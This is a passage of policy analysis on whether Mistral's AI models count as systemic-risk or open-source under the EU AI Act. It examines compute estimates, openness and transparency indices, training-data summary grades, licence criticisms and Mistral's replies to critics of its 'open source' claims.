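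A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of processors by their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the training time. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, each of which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a common training format. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, the cluster would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 24 days. At half that utilisation, it would take about 49 days. Developers usually train a flagship model for longer than that, so Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold, but nobody outside Mistral can be sure without knowing the training time.

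The result for Large 3 is less clear. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. By the first method, it would reach the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. By the second, it would reach it after 78 days of training at 50% utilisation or 156 days at 25%. The question also matters more for Large 3, which loses the exemption only if it counts as a systemic-risk model, whereas Large 4 appears to have lost it already through its licence.

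A model's parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether it reaches the threshold. According to Willison's *Mistral Large 2*, Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, far fewer than either successor. But it is a dense model, which uses every parameter for each token, so it would reach the threshold after training on only about 14 trillion tokens.

Crossing the threshold creates a presumption, but a provider can contest it. Mistral could argue, with some evidence, that Large 4 does not match the most advanced models. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

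Mistral's marketing would make the argument harder. The company said the preview ranked among the world's top five models on the same firm's cybersecurity index and scored highest of any model on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws. It led that test partly because closed models refused the task, but this would be unlikely to reassure a regulator concerned about cyberattacks. Mistral could not rely on its safeguards either, because the Commission does not accept planned or existing protections as a reason to take a model out of the category. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

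### What Mistral has declared

Mistral AI's legal page classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" without mentioning systemic risk. If that classification is right, Large 3 probably qualifies for the exemption, since it has an Apache 2.0 licence and Mistral has published the weights and basic information about the architecture and use. The page does not mention the exemption, and Mistral does not seem to have claimed it publicly for any model. The documentation Mistral offers suggests that it would rather comply than rely on the exemption.

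Large 4 appears to have no comparable public classification. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, which can happen before training starts because developers plan their computing in advance. The Act does not require the provider to announce this publicly, so the lack of an announcement from Mistral doesn't show that it failed to notify the Commission. Mistral's documentation marks Large 3, which probably qualifies for the exemption, as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs new users to Large 4, which probably doesn't qualify.

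The missing classification also affects companies that adapt Large 4. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If it can't find out or estimate the original amount, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For Large 4, the higher limit corresponds to further training on about 11.3 trillion tokens and the lower one to about 113 billion, which is well beyond an ordinary fine-tune but possible for a large company.

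Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*. It signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, while xAI signed only the last. The transparency chapter has its own exception for qualifying open-source models, so Mistral did not give up the exemption by signing. Any provider may sign the safety chapter, so Mistral's signature is not an admission that it has a systemic-risk model.

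The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models, or order providers to withdraw them from the market. Large 3, Devstral 2 and Large 4 now fall under these rules. Models that Mistral released before August 2025, including Mixtral and Large 2, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mistral will not have to retrain them, and it may leave gaps in their training-data summaries where information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, if it explains why. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the separate timetable for high-risk uses of AI.

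### Does the exemption reward open-washing?

inno3's *Open source and AI*, an analysis from a French open-source consultancy, calls the Act's definition minimalist and argues that it opens the door to open-washing. A developer can qualify without giving anyone the training data or a practical way to reproduce the model. If the law treats such a model as open source, the developer gets both lighter duties and an official-sounding reason to use the term.

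Inno3 wrongly lists Mistral 7B-Instruct, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, among models with restrictive terms. Devstral 2 would have been a better example. The Commission's guidelines deal fairly well with this kind of open-washing, since they exclude research licences and size-based thresholds from the exemption. Meta's Llama licence, another of inno3's examples, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which is almost exactly the restriction the Commission describes.

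The objection about data is stronger, because weights reveal little about how a model was trained. The Act nonetheless treats a model with public weights and basic documentation as highly transparent, and on that basis excuses its provider from keeping a technical file on training and testing. That file would have explained the training to a regulator.

The two remaining duties partly make up for this. The training-content summary gives the public some information about the data even when the developer would prefer to give none, and the Commission can still demand information from an exempt provider. Neither gives outsiders the training code or enough detail to repeat the training. The Commission could not have used its guidelines to require developers to release data, because the guidelines interpret the Act, which has no such requirement.

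Mistral has little legal incentive to stretch the term "open source", since the exemption spares it from preparing only two sets of documents. The term is probably more useful in marketing. A company that wrongly claims the exemption may be fined for missing documentation, but the AI Act does not stop Mistral from calling Devstral 2 open source in an announcement.

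## The open-washing charge and the audits behind it

Objections to Mistral's use of the term "open source" have come mainly from researchers and developers. On 2 December 2025, the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing because it treats "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing. Liesenfeld, who studies AI openness at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued that this deprives more open projects of support. His example was Apertus, a family of models that the Swiss AI Initiative publishes along with information on all their training data. He also called it "jarring" that Mistral had just signed a letter championing open data.

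He wrote that Large 3 fills a gap for high-performance European models and helps organisations govern their data locally. But he said that without documented data, "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". The claim about performance is too strong, since anyone with enough hardware can test Large 3 on new questions, even if its training data may have included older ones.

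The claim about Apertus is hard to test, because Liesenfeld gives no figures on funding, users or press coverage. The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, so Large 3 did not stop the project, though it may have drawn some users away. Mistral has also helped the project, whose tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces a model processes) builds on one of Mistral's, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

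### The letter Mistral signed

The Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), dated 13 November, is addressed to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Commission President von der Leyen. Mozilla and other organisations prepared it, and more than 40 signed, including Mistral and the OSI. Two other signatories, the think tank Open Future and Trinity College Dublin's ADAPT Centre, employ people who later criticised Mistral's data disclosure.

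The signatories praise open data as a way to protect Europe's languages and cultures. They ask governments to make publicly funded, public-domain and other non-sensitive public-sector data easier to reuse, but they do not promise to publish their own training data. Mistral trains models, so it would benefit from the policy it endorsed. Liesenfeld therefore goes too far in accusing it of ignoring principles it had publicly supported, at least if he means a commitment to release data.

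In another passage, more awkward for Mistral, the signatories define open source as technology that is "free to use, inspect, adapt, and share" and argue that it "enables independent audits". An independent auditor can test Large 3's behaviour but can't inspect its data.

### How the openness index works

Liesenfeld's charge rests on several years of comparing models. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that a single yes-or-no label hides too much, because a developer can open some parts of a system and close others. They checked 14 features of each system, covering availability, documentation and access. Each feature scored 1 point if open, 0.5 if partial and 0 if closed, and they ranked the systems by total score. They linked every judgement to public evidence so that others could challenge it.

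The two researchers applied this method to 40 text generators and six image generators. OLMo and BLOOMZ ranked near the top of the text list, while Mistral ranked in the lower part with Meta, Google, Microsoft and Cohere. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and the researchers recommended calling these "open weight rather than open source". They blamed Mistral and Meta in particular for pulling down the average, because so many smaller developers build on their weights and inherit the gaps in information.

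The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced in February 2025, continues this work. Its April 2026 entry for Large 3 covers 12 items. The table compares the main ones with what the Swiss developers report about Apertus 1.5:

| Item | Mistral Large 3 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for initial training | No information | 18 large datasets named with their licences, and a full list on GitHub |
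| Data for fine-tuning | No information | Preparation code for version 1 published, for 1.5 promised |
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Published | Published |
| Training code | None found | Data-preparation code partly published |
| Preprint | None found | Technical report for version 1 |

The European Open Source AI Index also found no peer-reviewed paper, code documentation, hardware information or datasheet for Large 3. It did find a model card, which mostly explains how to run the model. The licence is Apache 2.0, but the index's criterion is whether approved licences cover the whole project, including the data and training code. If the licence and the model card each earn half a point and the two sets of weights earn one each, Large 3 scores 3 out of 12 under the 2024 method.

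In the index's list of 27 August 2026, Apertus ranked second, OLMo ranked fourth and Large 3 ranked 96th of about 120 models. Large 3's exact position means little, because it is one of a dozen consecutive models listed in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests they tied. OpenAI's GPT OSS and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ranked higher, and Alibaba's Qwen and xAI's Grok 2 ranked lower.

The index contains mistakes. In December 2025 its Large 3 entry still cited 2023 pages about Mistral 7B, and the April 2026 version links to a Chinese company's model as evidence for the model card. It also lists no hardware information, although The Decoder had reported the number and type of processors at launch. None of these mistakes affects the finding on data.

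The equal weighting matters more. Half of the 12 items concern documentation, so a company that publishes no academic papers loses points even if it shares everything else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that someone who needs to know what is in the training data could weight it more heavily. A hospital that only wants to run a model privately could reasonably ignore most of the list.

### Stanford's transparency index

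Two other audits measure what companies disclose, whether or not they release models for download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their data to how they handle misuse. Mistral got 18 points, against an average of about 41. Only xAI and Midjourney did worse, with 14 each, and IBM came first with 95.

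Mistral scored zero on all 12 indicators for data acquisition, which cover disclosure of details such as the five largest public datasets, the name of the company's web crawler (a program that collects pages automatically), and the pay of people who write training examples. It also scored zero on the eight other data indicators, one of which requires lists of public and purchasable training data, a requirement the researchers borrowed from the OSI's definition.

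Mistral scored 55 points in the previous edition, in May 2024, according to Stanford (2025). For the 2025 edition, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators. They also compiled Mistral's report from public information because the company did not submit one, whereas in 2024 companies had submitted their own reports and could add new facts. The drop therefore does not mean that Mistral withdrew two-thirds of what it had disclosed.

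Still, these changes probably don't explain the whole drop. Anthropic did not submit a report either and lost only five points, while OpenAI lost 14 under the same new indicators. Meta's loss of 29 was the closest to Mistral's 37.

The total is weak evidence about open-washing. The researchers assessed Medium 3, which Mistral never released for download, and only one of the 100 indicators covers open weights. Writer, which does not release its flagship's weights, ranked among the three most transparent companies. Large 3 would have earned the point for weights but probably none for data, because Mistral refused to discuss the datasets for any of its models.

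### Grading Mistral's training-content summaries

Mistral has since had to disclose more, because the AI Act requires a public summary of training content. At first it disclosed very little. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), published a week after Large 3's release, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller quoted everything Mistral had written about the model's training data, a short paragraph that mentioned public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and material from users of Mistral's products. It named no dataset and gave no quantities. Warso and Keller said it did not "remotely resemble" the detail the official template requires, and they criticised OpenAI and Google for the same failure. They suspected the companies were waiting for someone else to go first while the Commission could not yet fine them.

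Early in 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) still found no summaries of training content from the major providers. By the end of July, Mistral AI had published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers the small model Ministral 3 3B. The document is dated 2025, evidently by mistake, since it gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025.

The summary follows the template and includes specific details. Mistral used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and up to a billion images, collected up to July 2025. It also used data from people who had not opted out, and synthetic data from models including its own Small 3.1 and Medium 3. But it names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and does not say which version it used. Mistral confirms that it used crawlers but writes "NA" where their names should go. It describes the websites in general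 terms, such as "general-knowledge websites", instead of listing them.

Blankvoort and Pandit's group, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), grades these summaries. According to its *Methodology* (2026), reviewers answer up to 242 questions and weight each from 1 to 25 by importance. A summary's score is the weighted points it earns as a percentage of the maximum. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that earned full points on only the first would score 96% for that section.

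The reviewers give separate marks for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). A grade of C covers scores from 50 to just under 60, and the lab labels it "marginal".

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.90 (A) | 97.14 (A+) |
| Apertus 1.5 | 86 (B+) | 96 (A+) |
| Ministral 3 3B | 57.93 (C) | 58.93 (C) |
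| Mistral Large 3 | 54 (C) | 58 (C) |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 66 (C+) | 47 (D+) |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 60 (C+) | 53 (C) |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | 58 (C) | 49 (D+) |

Ministral scored about 40% on both measures for its account of crawled data, in which AIAL found no list of domains. The account also omits the names of the crawlers, and website owners need those names to block particular crawlers. Mistral did better on data processing, where it received full marks for transparency.

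Mistral's disclosure is poor compared with that of Apertus but ordinary for a large commercial developer. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* rates it slightly more useful than that of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. It credits Mistral for publishing a separate summary for each model, although those for the three Ministral models are largely identical.

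The grades measure how well a company fills in a form, and a small omission can lower them a lot. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) shows that the new Swiss model at first got only 54.24% for transparency, less than Ministral. Its developers had named their datasets in detail, but they ticked a box saying they used crawlers and left out the section describing those crawlers. The lab has since raised the grade to B+.

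The grades also don't show whether a summary is true, because the reviewers assume that the information is correct unless the document contradicts itself. They regard a low grade as a sign of possible non-compliance, but the Commission's AI Office and the courts decide whether Mistral has broken the law. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. It also lists Devstral 2 among 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one.

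### The complaint about licences

Mistral released Devstral 2 a week after Large 3, and this time developers objected to the "modified MIT" licence, which shuts out larger companies. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Devstral 2* entry, Mistral also published only the fine-tuned weights, not the base model's.

Willison (2025), in *Devstral 2*, called the licence "janky". VentureBeat (2025) quoted an X user who called the name "misleading at best" and described the terms as a proprietary licence with MIT-like attribution rules. This criticism is sound because developers know MIT as one of the shortest and most permissive licences, and many would not expect a clause that bars large companies even from internal use.

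Neither article was hostile to the release as a whole. Mistral published a smaller model, Devstral Small 2, at the same time under the plain Apache 2.0 licence. It scored 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against 72.2% for the restricted model, and it can run on a good laptop. VentureBeat reported that developers were enthusiastic about it and suggested it for large companies that don't want to negotiate a licence. Mistral's critics could still object to the missing data, but they could hardly object to the smaller model's licence.

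### Replies to the critics

Mistral's main argument for releasing weights is independence. In the letter to European leaders, Mistral and the other signatories argued that open technology lets governments and companies run and adapt systems on infrastructure they choose. VentureBeat makes a similar case for companies in finance, health care and defence whose data can't leave their own networks, and Liesenfeld accepts the point about local control. Local control is a strong reason to publish weights, but it doesn't settle whether the model is open source.

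The weights also let other people build projects that are more open. Eurus, which the group OpenBMB built on Mixtral 8x22B, ranks 22nd in the openness index, far above Large 3. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are right that such models inherit Mistral's undisclosed data, but the developers of these models can still document everything they add.

Mistral says it keeps its training data secret for commercial reasons. Others also cite legal risk. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concede that opening up data can expose a developer to lawsuits, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The risk is real, but copyright holders want to see the data because it could show whether they have grounds to sue. The Apertus team reduced its legal risk by choosing permissively licensed datasets and removing websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from data collected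 years earlier.

Warso and Keller reject the commercial argument, at least for the summaries. They think all the major developers train on roughly the same public data, so a list of websites would reveal nothing valuable. If they are right, a developer's advantage lies more in how it filters and mixes the data. The OSI asks for those details, which the EU template largely omits. Mistral therefore has a better trade-secrecy argument for not meeting the OSI's definition than for not naming its crawlers.

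Limits on commercial hosting have a business rationale too. Without them, a cloud company could sell access to Large 4 at a low price because it had not paid to train the model. Mistral made a broader version of this argument in 2024 to justify its Non-Production License. But open-source licences deliberately allow competitors to sell the same product, so the argument justifies a different kind of licence, which should not be called open source. The limits also fit poorly with the letter's promise of "infrastructure of their own choosing", since Mistral decides which hosts may sell access to Large 4.

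Mistral calls Large 4 "open-weight", partly adopting the term that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse recommended for models of this kind. The charge of confusing "open-weight" with "open-source" applies better to Large 3's marketing and the announcement of Devstral 2.

The policy paper *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that Europe should invest without waiting for agreement on the definition. It proposes that the EU make the OSI's definition the minimum for funding, which would exclude Mistral's current models, and reward developers who go further.
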